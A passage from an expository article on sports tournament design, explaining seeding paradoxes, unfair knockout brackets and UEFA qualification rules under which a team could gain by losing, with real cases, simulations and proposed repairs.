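Csató concedes that he has only hypothetical cases and that such rules rarely give a team a reason to lose that it can recognize before the match. Uruguay could not have known where the line between the pots would fall, since the relevant European matches took place in October and November. But a team that is certain to qualify doesn't need to know this, because replacing a fellow qualifier with a team that has a lower coefficient can only help its seeding.

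### Taking over a rival's coefficient

To fix this problem, Csató proposes seeding each qualified team by the highest coefficient among the teams ranked below it in its qualifying tournament. In his illustration, a club keeps its own coefficient if that is higher, and the argument also holds for that version.

In the example, A now gets B's coefficient of 70 whether it wins or loses, because it finishes above B either way. The other qualifier also gets 70, because it is either B itself or C, which must have finished above B to go through. Csató breaks ties in favour of the team that finished higher, so A is second among the eight whatever its result against C.

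The general argument rests on the fact that a loss never improves a team's position in a points table. Any team that finishes below A after A loses a match would also have finished below A if A had won it. Losing therefore cannot add teams to the set from which A takes its coefficient, so it cannot raise the highest coefficient in that set. Every team that finishes above A has at least as high a seeding value, because it also finishes above all the teams below A. The league rivals seeded ahead of A are therefore exactly the qualified teams that finished above it, and losing cannot reduce their number. A cannot affect the values of teams from other leagues.

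This protects only the seeding. A team that wants to win the whole competition would still rather have C in it than B, just as a team in a group of three may lose in order to eliminate its stronger rival. Csató's proposition lists two other safe arrangements, in which only one team qualifies or all of them do. Having a single qualifier also removes the motive to help a weaker team qualify.

Csató applied the repair to the 2020/21 Champions League. Fifteen of the 32 clubs receive a higher value, but only seven change pots:

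| Club | League position | Own coefficient | New value | Taken from | Change of pot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marseille | France, 2nd | 31 | 83 | Lyon (7th) | 4 to 2 |
| Rennes | France, 3rd | 14 | 83 | Lyon (7th) | 4 to 3 |
| Borussia Mönchengladbach | Germany, 4th | 26 | 61 | Bayer Leverkusen (5th) | 4 to 3 |
| Ajax | Netherlands, 1st | 69.5 | 69.5 | – | 2 to 3 |
| Red Bull Salzburg | Austria, 1st | 53.5 | 53.5 | – | 3 to 4 |
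| Olympiacos | Greece, 1st | 43 | 43 | – | 3 to 4 |
| Krasnodar | Russia, 3rd | 35.5 | 44 | CSKA Moscow (4th) | 3 to 4 |

The gains go to clubs from strong leagues, where a team with little European history can finish above one with a long record. Csató welcomes this because a league season has more matches than a European campaign, so luck matters less, and because the rule helps underdogs in the big leagues. The smaller role of luck is a good reason to rate Marseille above Lyon, but a weaker one to rate it above Ajax, which plays in a different league.

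Sziklai, Biró and Csató (2021), in *The efficacy of tournament designs*, found that seeding can make a format up to 10% better at ranking the teams, but only if the organisers have reliable information about the teams' strength. Data from past seasons could show whether a beaten rival's record predicts a club's results better than the club's own record does.

UEFA already does something similar. If it has to draw a qualifying round before it knows who will take part, it gives an undecided place the higher coefficient of the two clubs competing for it. Other methods are also strategyproof. For the 2020 European Championship, UEFA ranked the entrants by their results in qualifying, which works only if the qualifying groups are comparable. Guyon suggested basing a club's coefficient on how it qualified, so that the Spanish runner-up would be seeded by the past results of Spanish runners-up.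 This is strategyproof as long as higher places have better records.

### When the second seed has the better bracket

A knockout bracket can make a weaker player more likely to win the title than a stronger one, even when the seeding is correct. The mathematician Allen Schwenk showed this in 2000 with a model in which player i beats player j with a fixed probability. Players are numbered so that each has at least a 50% chance of beating any higher-numbered player and does at least as well as that player against everyone else, which makes it hard to dispute that player 1 is the best. Schwenk found probabilities for eight players that make player 2 more likely than player 1 to win the standard bracket (recounted in Hegarty, Martinsson and Wedin, 2018, *The "No Justice in the Universe" phenomenon*).

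The following example, with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. Players 1 and 2 are strong, players 3, 4 and 5 are average, and players 6, 7 and 8 are weak. Strong players beat average ones 60% of the time and weak ones 90% of the time, and average players beat weak ones 60% of the time. Players in the same group are evenly matched, except that player 1 beats player 2 in 55% of their matches.

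In the standard bracket, player 1 opens against 8 and then meets 4 or 5, so its semi-final opponent is always average. Player 2 opens against 7 and then meets 3 or 6, and 40% of the time it meets 6, a weak player. As a result, player 2 reaches the final 65% of the time, compared with 54% for player 1, and wins the title 34.4% of the time, compared with 32.3%. If the two swapped seeds, player 1's chance of winning the title would rise to 37.9%.

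College basketball in the United States has a milder version of the problem. In the sixteen-team regional brackets of its national tournament, the winner of the match between seeds 8 and 9 usually faces seed 1 next. Seed 10 has a harder first match, against seed 7, but then usually meets seed 2. *On Tournament Design* (Fried, 2024) explains that the difference in strength tends to be much larger between seeds 1 and 2 than between seeds 7 and 8, so seed 10 is the better position. *A theory of knockout tournament seedings* (Karpov, 2015) reports that seeds 10 and 11 have won more matches on average than seeds 8 and 9 and have typically gone further.

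### Unfairness and a reason to lose

A tournament is unfair if it gives a better player a smaller chance of the title than a worse one. Schwenk's bracket is unfair, but losing never helps a player in it, as in any knockout on its own. Players have a reason to lose only if their earlier results affect their seeds. In the example, player 1 would then want to finish second in the earlier competition. A basketball team is less able to exploit its bracket, because a committee chooses the seeds and a team that loses too often may not get in.

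A team can also have a reason to lose when the bracket is fair. Horen and Riezman proved in 1985 that the standard four-player bracket always gives a better player at least as good a chance of winning as a weaker one. Zhou (2020), in *Best Strategy for Each Team in The Regular Season to Win Champion*, studied a four-team round robin that seeds this bracket, with ties on wins broken by lot. Fifteen standings are possible before the last round. The best team should always try to win in eight of them and always lose in four, and in the other three the answer depends on the teams' strengths.

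In one of the four cases, the best team has two wins, the second-best and the weakest have one each, and the third-best has none. The best team now plays the second-best, and the third-best plays the weakest. Suppose the third-best team wins its match. If the best team also wins, its three rivals are level on one win, and the drawing of lots matches it with the second-best team in the semi-final a third of the time. If the best team loses, the two strongest teams both have two wins and cannot meet before the final. Losing hurts the best team if the weakest team wins the other match, but Zhou shows that losing is still better for it overall. This result depends largely on the drawing of lots, and a tie-break by goal difference would change the cases.

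The more familiar problem in practice is that the league table doesn't reflect the teams' true strength. At the 2006 Olympics, the Swedish ice hockey team lost its last group match 3–0 to Slovakia and finished third in its group. It therefore met Switzerland in the quarter-final instead of Canada, which had surprisingly finished behind the Swiss. Sweden won the gold medal. In 2011 its star Peter Forsberg seemed to admit that the team had thrown the match, though people still dispute what he meant.

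### Can a tournament be honest and still unfair?

No fixed bracket for eight players is fair for every set of probabilities that fits Schwenk's model, so organisers who want fairness have to rearrange the bracket during the tournament or draw lots. One way to rearrange it is to pair the highest remaining seed with the lowest after every round, as the National Football League does in each of its conferences. In 1982, F. K. Hwang published a proof that this is fair for brackets without byes, but Fried showed that the proof is wrong.

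In Fried's counterexample for the NFL's seven-team format, upsets are rare. The sixth seed needs three upsets to win the title, because it has to beat seeds 3 and 1, and another team has to beat seed 2. The seventh seed needs only two, because it plays seed 2 in the first round.

Schwenk's remedy was to keep seeds 1 and 2 in place and shuffle the others within classes (3 and 4, 5 to 8, and so on). Hegarty and colleagues say this is enough to guarantee fairness, but Fried found win probabilities for eight players under which the third seed does better than the second. Chen and Hwang proved in 1988 that a completely random draw is fair if nobody has a bye. A random draw also removes any reason to lose on purpose to get a better seed, but the two best players may meet in the first round.

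A random draw treats every player alike, and in a plain knockout nobody gains by losing. Hegarty and colleagues asked whether any tournament with these two properties must be fair. They call a tournament "symmetric" if renaming the players changes only the names, and "honest" if it is monotone at every stage, whatever the players' strengths and even if earlier results decide who plays next.

The answer is no for three or more players. In a small tournament of the kind they construct, a random draw picks one of three players to sit out, and the other two play each other twice. If one of them wins both matches, a coin toss between that player and the one sitting out decides the title. If they win one each, the coin toss is between the two of them. Winning at least one match gives a player a 50% chance of the title and losing both gives none, so nobody gains by losing.

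Now suppose player 1 always beats player 3 and the other pairings are even. Player 1 is the best player but wins the title with probability 3/8, compared with 5/12 for player 2. When player 2 sits out, player 1 always wins both matches, and player 2 has a 1/2 chance of the title without playing. When player 1 sits out, the other two are evenly matched, so half the time they win one match each and player 1 has no chance of the title.

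The unfairness in this example is not caused by the fact that a player who has won the first match has nothing to gain from the second. Hegarty and colleagues prove that tournaments in which a win always strictly helps can get arbitrarily close to the same chances.

Fairness does not guarantee honest play either. For example, two players might meet once, with the title going to the winner with probability 0.9 and to the loser with probability 0.1. If the organisers draw the lot after the match, losing never helps. If they draw it beforehand, one time in ten the title will go to the loser, and players who know this have a reason to lose. The better player's overall chance of the title is the same in both versions if both players try to win.

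## When two competitions lead to the same prize

In Csató's seeding paradox, a club that is sure to qualify loses a match to change which other club qualifies with it. When two competitions award places in the same event, a club may be able to earn its own place by losing a match in the same way.

In nearly every European country, football clubs play in a national league, which is a round robin, and a national cup, which is a knockout. Clubs can qualify for the next season's European competitions through either one. The top clubs in the league enter the Champions League, the clubs just below them enter the less lucrative Europa League, and the cup winner also earns a Europa League place. Strong clubs tend to do well in both the league and the cup, but a club that earns two places can use only one, so the other becomes vacant.

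In the early 2010s, the vacant place usually went to the beaten cup finalist if the cup winner had qualified for the Champions League through its league position, and to the next club in the league if the cup winner had finished in a Europa League position. A club just below the Europa League positions therefore wanted the cup winner to finish third rather than second.

### A match that Lokomotiv Moscow should have lost

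*Winning by Losing* (Dagaev and Sonin, 2013) shows where this could lead, using the 2011/12 Russian season. The top two teams in the league qualified for the Champions League, and the next three qualified for the Europa League along with the cup winner. With one round left, Lokomotiv Moscow was sixth, four points behind Anzhi, and could not climb any higher. Its last match was against Spartak Moscow. Dynamo Moscow and Rubin Kazan had reached the cup final.

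Suppose Dynamo wins the cup and its last league match, against Kuban, and Rubin draws with CSKA Moscow. In the table, Anzhi loses to Zenit, but that result does not affect the argument. The league ranks clubs level on points by number of wins.

| Club | Points with one round left | If Lokomotiv beats Spartak | If Lokomotiv loses to Spartak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zenit | 85 | 1st, Champions League | 1st, Champions League |
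| CSKA | 73 | 3rd, Europa League | 4th, Europa League |
| Spartak | 72 | 4th, Europa League | 2nd, Champions League |
| Dynamo | 71 | 2nd, Champions League | 3rd, Europa League |
| Anzhi | 70 | 5th, Europa League | 5th, Europa League |
| Lokomotiv | 66 | 6th, no place | 6th, Europa League |
| Rubin | 65 | 7th, Europa League as beaten finalist | 7th, no place |

If Lokomotiv wins or draws, Dynamo stays second and goes to the Champions League, and its Europa League place from the cup passes to Rubin. If Lokomotiv loses, Spartak overtakes Dynamo, which drops to third. Dynamo then qualifies for the Europa League through both the league and the cup, so the spare place goes to the sixth-placed club, Lokomotiv.

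None of this happened, because Rubin won the cup. Even if Dynamo had won it, losing to Spartak would have been risky for Lokomotiv. If Rubin had beaten CSKA and Dynamo had not beaten Kuban, Lokomotiv would have qualified by beating Spartak and missed out by losing. To be sure that losing would help, Lokomotiv would have needed news from the other matches.

### Heerenveen against Feyenoord

Two days before that Russian season reached this point, the same flaw affected a real match in the Netherlands. *When UEFA rules had inspired unfair behavior on the field* (Csató, 2018) describes Heerenveen's situation before its last league match, at home to Feyenoord on 6 May 2012. Feyenoord was second in the Dutch league with 67 points, PSV Eindhoven was third with 66, Heerenveen was fourth with 64, and AZ Alkmaar had 62. PSV had already won the cup.

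A win would have secured Heerenveen a place in the Europa League qualifying rounds, but a draw was risky. If Heerenveen drew and PSV and AZ both won, AZ would push Heerenveen down to fifth on goal difference, and PSV would pass Feyenoord and go to the Champions League, with PSV's cup place going to the beaten finalist, Heracles. Heerenveen would then have to win a four-club play-off. If Heerenveen lost to Feyenoord, Feyenoord would be certain of second place and PSV could not go to the Champions League, so even fifth place would be enough for Heerenveen to avoid the play-off.

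A defeat could therefore never be worse for Heerenveen than a draw, whatever the other results, and it might be better. Heerenveen lost 3–2, and PSV and AZ both won. An equaliser would have put Heerenveen in the play-off and PSV in the Champions League. Csató thinks Heerenveen would probably have tried harder to score if the rule had not existed, but there is little evidence for this. The betting odds gave no sign that anyone expected a deliberate defeat. A check for monotonicity would not have revealed the flaw, because winning was never worse for Heerenveen than losing.

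### Why no rule works for two leagues

Dagaev and Sonin showed that neither a better ranking method nor a better rule for vacant places can remove the problem when the places come from two or more round robins with the same teams.

When two leagues lead to the same prize, a team can gain by losing. Suppose teams A, B, C and D play in two leagues, and the winner of each qualifies for an international tournament. If one team wins both, the runner-up in League 1 gets the vacant place. A has won League 1, with B second. In League 2, C has finished its matches one point ahead of A, and A's last match is against B, which can no longer win that league. If B beats A, C wins League 2 and B doesn't qualify. If B loses, A wins both leagues and B takes the vacant place. Giving the place to the runner-up in League 2 instead would not help, because the same problem could then arise with the leagues swapped.

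The theorem covers two or more round robins. It assumes that there are at least four teams, that there are more teams than places, and that each round robin awards at least one place. A place in the international tournament is the only prize, and prizes are noncumulative, so a team gains nothing by earning a second one. The ranking method can be any that puts a team with a better record of wins and draws above a team with a worse one. Vacancies can be filled by any rule that does not skip a team in favour of one ranked below it in the same round robin. Under these conditions, there is always some set of results in which a team qualifies if it loses a certain match but not if it wins, with every other result unchanged.

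A league combined with a cup is easier to fix. No team gains by losing a cup match, so the rules only need to remove the incentive to lose league matches. Dagaev and Sonin compared the four possible rules for giving vacancies to the league or the cup, depending on whether the cup winner had qualified for the Champions League or the Europa League. Only the rule that gives every vacancy to the league removes that incentive.

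This works because the cup winner's league position no longer matters. In the Russian case, the six places would go to the cup winner and the best five of the other clubs in the league, and a club can't get into that five by losing. The beaten finalist gets no place for reaching the final, which seems a minor drawback, since it can still qualify through the league.

In the published version, Dagaev and Sonin (2018) extended the analysis to systems with several round robins and knockouts. UEFA corrected the Europa League rule starting with the 2015/16 season, two years after the working paper appeared.

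### The same mistake in the Champions League

That same season, UEFA introduced a Champions League entry rule with a similar flaw. Csató (2018), in *UEFA Champions League entry has not satisfied strategyproofness in three seasons*, found that the flaw lasted from 2015/16 to 2017/18. Article 3.04 guaranteed the Europa League winner a place in the play-offs, the round before the group stage. If the Champions League winner had also qualified for the group stage through its domestic league, its spare place went to the Europa League winner, which could then skip the play-offs. When the two winners came from the same country, the Europa League winner therefore benefited if the other club finished high enough in their league to qualify for the group stage.

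Csató's example takes the 2016/17 season, when Manchester United won the Europa League, and supposes that Manchester City had won the Champions League. City finished third in England, the last position that led straight to the group stage, with 78 points, and Liverpool finished fourth with 76. If United had won its September match against City instead of losing 2–1, City would have had 75 points and Liverpool would have finished third. City would then have taken the group-stage place reserved for the Champions League winner, which would otherwise have gone to United, and United would have had to win a play-off to qualify.

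United could not have known in September what would happen in May, and Csató concedes that a team would probably never have wanted to lose, because winning had the higher expected value. In two of the three seasons, the winners of both competitions were Spanish, but the Champions League winner was safely among its league's top clubs. Csató objects mainly that the rule is unfair because it can punish a better result.

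He again proposed filling the vacancy from the domestic league. In the three seasons, this would have put Valencia, Villarreal and Liverpool, which finished fourth in their leagues, in the group stage and the Europa League winners in the play-offs. UEFA instead guaranteed the Europa League winner a group-stage place from 2018/19. The winner's league result then no longer affected the stage at which it entered, so the bad incentive disappeared.

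*Misaligned incentives in sports* (Csató and Ilyin, 2024) describes a new version of this problem that began with the 2024/25 season. UEFA now awards an extra Champions League place to each of the two countries whose clubs did best in Europe the season before. Each place goes to the country's highest-placed club that has not qualified through its league, but only after UEFA has filled any vacancies left by the holders of the two European titles.

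Germany had earned one of these extra places in 2024, when Borussia Dortmund reached the Champions League final. The top four in Germany qualified through the league. Eintracht Frankfurt was certain to finish sixth, and its last league match was against RB Leipzig. If Dortmund finished fifth and won the final, it would qualify as the titleholder and Frankfurt would get the extra place. If Dortmund finished fourth, the extra place would go to fifth-placed Leipzig, whatever happened in the final. Frankfurt therefore needed Leipzig to stay above Dortmund. Frankfurt would have had a reason to lose to Leipzig if Dortmund had beaten Hoffenheim at home in February, because Dortmund would then have entered the last round a point behind Leipzig. Dortmund lost that match 3–2 and was already sure to finish fifth before the last round.

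Csató and Ilyin suggest two repairs. First, UEFA could award the extra places before it deals with vacancies. This would prevent the Frankfurt case, but in rare cases the club first in line for a vacancy could still gain by losing a Champions League match to an opponent whose title win would create one. Second, UEFA could give a titleholder's vacancy to the next club in the same domestic league, as Dagaev and Sonin's result suggests. This removes the problem completely, because clubs from one country cannot meet in the opening phase and no club gains by losing a knockout match. But it would give more places to the strongest leagues, whose clubs win most of the titles, and UEFA may reasonably care more about that than about a rare flaw.

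### The Nations League as a second route

European national teams have had a second route to qualification since 2018, when UEFA launched the Nations League, in which teams play others of similar strength. In the European qualifiers for the 2022 World Cup, the ten group winners qualified directly and the ten runners-up went to play-offs. The two highest-ranked Nations League group winners that had not finished in the top two of their qualifying groups also entered the play-offs.

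A low-ranked Nations League winner could therefore benefit if higher-ranked winners did well in the qualifiers and no longer needed the second route. In *Quantifying incentive (in)compatibility*, Csató (2022) gives the example of Albania, which ranked eleventh among the Nations League winners and shared a qualifying group with eighth-ranked Hungary. The group also included England and Poland, so Albania was unlikely to finish in the top two. But it would still reach the play-offs if at least nine of the ten winners ranked above it finished in the top two of their groups. Albania could help Hungary do this by losing both their matches and trying its best against everyone else.

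Filling the vacancy from the qualifying groups would be strategyproof, but it would remove the reward for winning a Nations League group. Csató found no obvious fix that keeps the reward, so he measured how often the flaw would matter.

Each run of his simulation began with a random draw of the qualifying groups under UEFA's rules. He then simulated all the matches with Elo ratings and Poisson-distributed goals, as in his study of the 2022 World Cup. The home team's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, was 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is its rating minus the visitors' rating, plus 100 for playing at home. For Albania at home to Hungary, d was −89 and the expected score was 0.37. He converted the expected scores into average numbers of goals with a formula fitted to almost 30,000 international matches.

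When all the groups were complete, the program found the Nations League winner that had just missed the play-offs. If one of the two teams that took the Nations League places had been in its group, the program gave that rival 100 extra goals in both of their matches. If this lifted the rival into the top two, the run counted as a case in which the team that missed out would have gained by losing. The program checked the next team in line in the same way but never found a case.

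A team would have gained by losing in about 1.4% of ten million simulated runs. More than half of these cases involved Slovenia and Hungary. The draw put them in the same group about a tenth of the time, and Slovenia would have gained by losing to Hungary in about 8% of those runs. Csató then barred 14 pairs of teams from sharing a group, including Hungary with Slovenia, Montenegro and Albania. This cut the probability that a team would gain by losing to below 0.013%. The restrictions changed the teams' chances of reaching the World Cup by less than half a percentage point, except for Slovenia and Montenegro, which gained a little more.

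The 1.4% measures how often losing would have worked, judged after all the matches had been played. It does not measure how often a team would have been tempted to lose, since Albania would have had to decide with many matches still to play and might have lost twice for nothing. The measure is still well suited to comparing two versions of the draw. The restrictions would also be easy to add, because UEFA already keeps some countries apart for political and practical reasons.

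There is little sign that teams have acted on the incentive. According to Csató and Ilyin, Scelles and colleagues looked for such matches between 2018 and 2021 and found none.

### The 2026 qualifiers and after

UEFA kept the flaw for the 2026 World Cup and let more teams reach the play-offs through the Nations League. UEFA's *European play-off draw for the 2026 FIFA World Cup* lists 12 runners-up from the qualifying groups and four teams from the Nations League: Romania, Sweden, Northern Ireland and North Macedonia. The draw for those groups did not keep Nations League group winners apart, and it put Romania with San Marino, Wales with North Macedonia and Norway with Moldova.

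The enlargement gave even San Marino, which had never won a World Cup qualifier, a reason to lose. It had won a Nations League group against Liechtenstein and Gibraltar. According to FourFourTwo's *San Marino can qualify for the World Cup* (2025), six Nations League group winners were outside the top two in their qualifying groups in autumn 2025. The four highest-ranked would get play-off places. San Marino ranked last of the six, so it needed two of the others, Northern Ireland and Romania, to finish second in their qualifying groups.

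Romania was three points behind Bosnia and Herzegovina, with a goal difference of +5 against +8, and had two matches left, against Bosnia and then San Marino. If Romania beat Bosnia, it would draw level on points, and a big win over San Marino could then lift it into second place. But Romania lost 3–1 in Bosnia on 15 November, which ended its chance of finishing second, as Romania Insider's *Romania loses 1–3 to Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2025) reported.

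For the 2028 European Championship, UEFA has again reserved play-off places for the best-ranked Nations League group winners that do not qualify otherwise. A lower-ranked group winner will therefore still benefit when a higher-ranked one qualifies through its qualifying group.

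## Comparing teams from different groups and carrying results forward

European qualifiers had their own flaw before the Nations League existed. The number of places rarely divides evenly among the groups, so UEFA often has to rank second- or third-placed teams that have never played one another. In the qualifiers for the 2018 World Cup, 54 European teams in nine groups competed for 13 places. The nine winners qualified, and eight of the nine runners-up went to play-offs for the other four places. UEFA decided which runner-up to leave out by comparing the runners-up on points, then goal difference, then goals scored.

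Teams from different groups are harder to compare when the groups differ in size. If the teams in a group play each other twice, a runner-up plays eight matches in a group of five and ten in a group of six, where the two extra matches are against the last-placed team. When UEFA drew the 2018 World Cup qualifying groups, two of the nine had only five teams, so it ignored matches against sixth-placed teams when comparing runners-up. Gibraltar and Kosovo joined FIFA in May 2016 and brought every group up to six, but UEFA kept the rule, arguing that the late additions might have unbalanced the groups.

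### Why Bulgaria needed a draw

Csató's Bulgarian scenario uses the real results of the first eight rounds and of the other eight groups, and invents results only for the last two rounds of Group A. After the 8–0 win over France, Bulgaria plays its last match away to Luxembourg. Bulgaria finishes second whether it wins 1–0 or draws 1–1, but which team finishes last depends on the result.

| | Bulgaria wins 1–0 | Bulgaria draws 1–1 |
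|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria's points from all ten matches | 18 | 16 |
| Fifth in the group | Belarus, 8 points | Luxembourg, 9 points |
| Sixth in the group | Luxembourg, 8 points | Belarus, 8 points |
| Matches that UEFA drops | 4–3 and 1–0 wins over Luxembourg | 1–0 win and 1–2 defeat against Belarus |
| Points that Bulgaria loses with them | 6 | 3 |
| Bulgaria's record among the runners-up | 12 points, goal difference +3 | 13 points, goal difference +4 |
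| Place among the nine runners-up | 9th, out | 5th, play-offs |

If Bulgaria wins, Luxembourg finishes last, behind Belarus on goal difference, and UEFA drops Bulgaria's two wins against Luxembourg. If they draw, Luxembourg finishes above Belarus, and UEFA drops Bulgaria's win and defeat against Belarus. Bulgaria still finishes second because it has scored four more goals than Sweden, which also has 16 points and a goal difference of +4. Bulgaria takes the play-off place from Slovakia, which has 12 points.

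A 0–0 draw would also give Bulgaria 13 points, so it would not need to concede a goal. A defeat would drop it to fourth in the group. Luxembourg would have no reason to resist, because a draw would lift it off the bottom.

The trick works only if the team improves its record in the comparison, keeps its place in the group, and gets a different outcome because of the better record. A match on 15 November 1995 met the first two conditions. France led Israel 2–0 in the 89th minute of its last qualifier for the 1996 European Championship and was certain to finish second. The six best of the eight runners-up qualified directly, and the other two met in a play-off. UEFA ranked the runners-up only on their matches against the first, third and fourth teams in their groups.

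At 2–0, Israel would finish fifth, and France's record among the runners-up would be 10 points, eight goals scored and two conceded. If France scored two own goals, Israel would tie Poland on points and finish fourth on away goals. France's two draws with Israel would then count in place of its two draws with Poland, for a record of 10 points, nine goals scored and three conceded. That is slightly better, with the same points and goal difference but one more goal scored. The match ended 2–0, and Csató (2017), in *Was Zidane honest or well-informed?*, asks why France didn't score the own goals. The simplest answer is that the extra goal could not have affected whether France was among the best six.

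### Which comparisons are safe

Csató's theorems show when a comparison between groups gives teams a reason to do worse. Take a team x that enters the comparison. Let H be the set of teams above x in its group, L the set of teams below it, and C the set of opponents whose matches count. Suppose that points come first in both the group table and the comparison, and that every team in the comparison has the same number of matches counted. The system is strategyproof if at least one of these conditions holds in every group:

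- No team enters the comparison. A comparison that makes no difference to anyone's prize can be left out of account.
- The organisers fix C in advance, whatever the results.
- C depends only on the final order of the group, and it contains all of H or none of it, and all of L or none of it.

The third condition works because a team that does worse cannot overtake anyone. If x concedes more goals but keeps its place, the same teams are above and below it, so C does not change and x has only worsened its own result.

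The system is open to manipulation if a group sends a team into the comparison, the final group order alone decides which opponents' results count, and those opponents include some but not all of the teams ranked above it, or some but not all of those ranked below it. In 2018, the comparison counted results against three of the four teams below each runner-up, so a runner-up could change which of the four was left out.

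When runners-up from different groups of four are compared, there are seven ways to choose which opponents' results count. Three are safe: counting all three opponents, only the group winner, or only the two lower-placed teams. The other four count just one of the third- and fourth-placed teams, and a runner-up can exploit each of them.

The theorems do not cover rules under which C depends on the results in a more complicated way. Csató gives one such rule that is safe and another that is not, so organisers would have to check each such rule separately.

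### Nine real qualification systems

Csató applied the theorems to the European qualifiers for every World Cup and European Championship from 1990 to 2018, and found nine that a team could have manipulated:

| Qualifiers for | Groups | What the comparison decided | Matches dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro 1996 | 7 of six, 1 of five | Six best runners-up qualified, two played off | Against 5th and 6th |
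| World Cup 1998 | 4 of six, 5 of five | Best runner-up qualified, eight played off | Against 5th and 6th |
| Euro 2000 | 4 of six, 5 of five | Best runner-up qualified, eight played off | Against 5th and 6th |
| World Cup 2006 | 3 of seven, 5 of six | Two best runners-up qualified, six played off | Against 7th |
| World Cup 2010 | 8 of six, 1 of five | Eight best runners-up played off, one went out | Against 6th |
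| Euro 2012 | 6 of six, 3 of five | Best runner-up qualified, eight played off | Against 6th |
| World Cup 2014 | 8 of six, 1 of five | Eight best runners-up played off, one went out | Against 6th |
| Euro 2016 | 8 of six, 1 of five | Best third-placed team qualified, eight played off | Against 6th |
| World Cup 2018 | 9 of six | Eight best runners-up played off, one went out | Against 6th |

Csató knows of no team that tried to exploit any of them, and he did not estimate how often the chance would arise. Dagaev and Sonin had noticed the flaw in the qualifiers for 2014, where, after 80% of the matches had been played, a team might still have needed a draw instead of a win.

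Some of the other qualifying tournaments were safe from manipulation only because UEFA accepted a different kind of unfairness. For the 1990 World Cup, the runners-up in the four groups of five all qualified, while the runners-up in the three groups of four competed for two places. No team could gain by conceding a goal, but a runner-up's chances of qualifying depended on the size of its group.

### Two repairs

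If all the groups are the same size, the organisers can count every match, as UEFA could have done for 2018. That removes this flaw, though the comparison still depends on how weak the other teams in each group are. In simulations of the 2026 World Cup, Qi (*A Four-Section Bracket for the 48-team World Cup*, 2026) found that third-placed teams advanced more often when the fourth team in their group was weaker.

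The first of Csató's two proposed fixes for groups of unequal size is to decide before the tournament which matches to ignore. The extra team in a larger group comes from the last pot, so the organisers can ignore matches against that team wherever it finishes. If that team is itself being compared, they ignore its matches against the team from the pot above.

Luxembourg was in the last pot for 2018, so under this rule Bulgaria's two matches against it would not have counted in the comparison, whatever the scores. Bulgaria would have had 12 points whether it won or drew. The rule would have changed little else in 2018, because only two teams from the last pot, Luxembourg and Georgia, avoided last place.

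If everybody knows from the start which matches will be left out of the comparison, a strong team may try less hard in them. Csató considers this a minor drawback, since the matches still count in the group table and a team already has less reason to try against an opponent that is likely to finish last. It is also unpleasant to announce in advance that results against a team such as Gibraltar won't count in the comparison.

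The second repair changes the draw so that the organisers fill the pots from the bottom. The top pot is then the incomplete one, and the smaller groups lack a top seed instead of a weak team. More teams qualify directly from the larger groups, and the comparison uses only matches against teams below. With 53 teams in nine groups, as in the qualifiers for 2014, eight groups would have six teams and one would have five. The winners of the eight larger groups would qualify directly. Their runners-up would be compared with the winner of the small group, counting each team's eight matches against the four teams below it. This meets the third condition, because C contains all of L and none of H. But the winner of the small group might find it hard to accept that finishing first did not guarantee qualification.

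A third option is to count only matches against higher-placed teams. Csató rejects it for these qualifiers because it would discard most of the results and leave more to luck. It suits competitions that compare teams near the bottom of their groups, as in the 2018/19 Nations League, where UEFA planned to decide relegation by comparing third-placed teams on their matches against the top two.

UEFA still uses the rule that causes the problem in its Under-21 championship for 2025–27, which has the same qualifying system as Euro 2012. There are nine qualifying groups of five or six teams, and the best runner-up qualifies while the other eight play off, according to UEFA's *Article 13 Group formation and match system* (2025). Under UEFA's *Article 15 Play-offs* (2025), results against sixth-placed teams do not count in choosing that runner-up.

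The qualifiers for the 2028 European Championship will also compare teams from different groups. According to UEFA, the winners of twelve groups of four or five teams will qualify, along with the eight best runners-up. Denmark will play Switzerland, Scotland, Latvia and Malta, as Ryefelt (2026) reported in *Danmarks skæbne afgjort*, while a runner-up in a group of four will play two fewer matches than one in Denmark's group. If UEFA adjusts for this by dropping matches against fifth-placed teams, runners-up in the larger groups will be able to gain in the same way Bulgaria could have.

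### A match that neither team wanted to win

In Csató's scenario, Luxembourg would also be happy with a draw, but winning would not harm it. When Greece played Iceland on 3 April 2016, in the last qualifying stage of the European Under-17 Championship, a win would have eliminated the winning team. Csató (2020) analyses this match in *When neither team wants to win*.

The stage had eight groups of four, in which teams met once. The eight winners and the seven best runners-up qualified, and UEFA compared the runners-up without their matches against the fourth-placed teams in their groups. In the only unfinished group, France had 6 points, Austria had 2, and Greece and Iceland had 1 each. Greece and Iceland had both drawn 0–0 with Austria and lost 1–0 to France. The weakest runner-up in the finished groups was Poland, with 1 point, one goal scored and two conceded in the matches that counted.

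Austria was playing France at the same time. If Austria won, Greece and Iceland were both out. If it didn't, the winner of their match would finish second, with 4 points. But the loser would finish last in the group, so UEFA would drop the match between them, leaving the winner with 1 point, no goals scored and one conceded, a worse record than Poland's.

If Greece and Iceland drew and Austria lost, the three teams would each have 2 points, all from draws with one another. Goals scored in those matches would separate them, so any draw with goals would put Greece and Iceland above Austria. With Austria last, the match between Greece and Iceland would count in the comparison with Poland. After a 1–1 draw, the runner-up would have exactly Poland's record, and cards would decide between them. After a draw of 2–2 or higher, the runner-up would have a better record than Poland.

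Both teams therefore needed a draw of 2–2 or higher and a French win. Only one of them could then finish second, and the number of yellow and red cards, then the drawing of lots, would decide which one. Once the score was 2–2, a team's best plan would have been to provoke its opponents into fouls. Csató calls such a match "forced collusion", because neither team can ever gain from another goal and either may be harmed by one. In the 1982 match between West Germany and Austria, by contrast, a further goal would not have harmed the team that scored it.

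None of this happened. Austria beat France 2–1, which eliminated both teams, and their own match finished 1–0.

Csató also gives a general condition for this danger. Suppose the top a teams in a group of n qualify directly, the next b enter the comparison, and only matches against the top c count. Two teams can end up in the position of Greece and Iceland if b is at least 1, the comparison affects who qualifies, and a + b < c < n. Here a = 1, b = 1, c = 3 and n = 4. UEFA used this format until 2019. For the 2020 competition it decided to count all matches, which is an easy solution because every group has four teams.

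Deciding in advance which match to drop would also have worked, but both teams would then have been eliminated before the last round, and their match would have had nothing at stake.

UEFA still leaves out some results in League B of the 2026/27 Under-19 qualifiers, where it ignores matches against fourth-placed teams when ranking the top three teams in each group against teams from other groups (UEFA's *Article 15 League and overall rankings* (2025)).

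### Carrying results into the next stage

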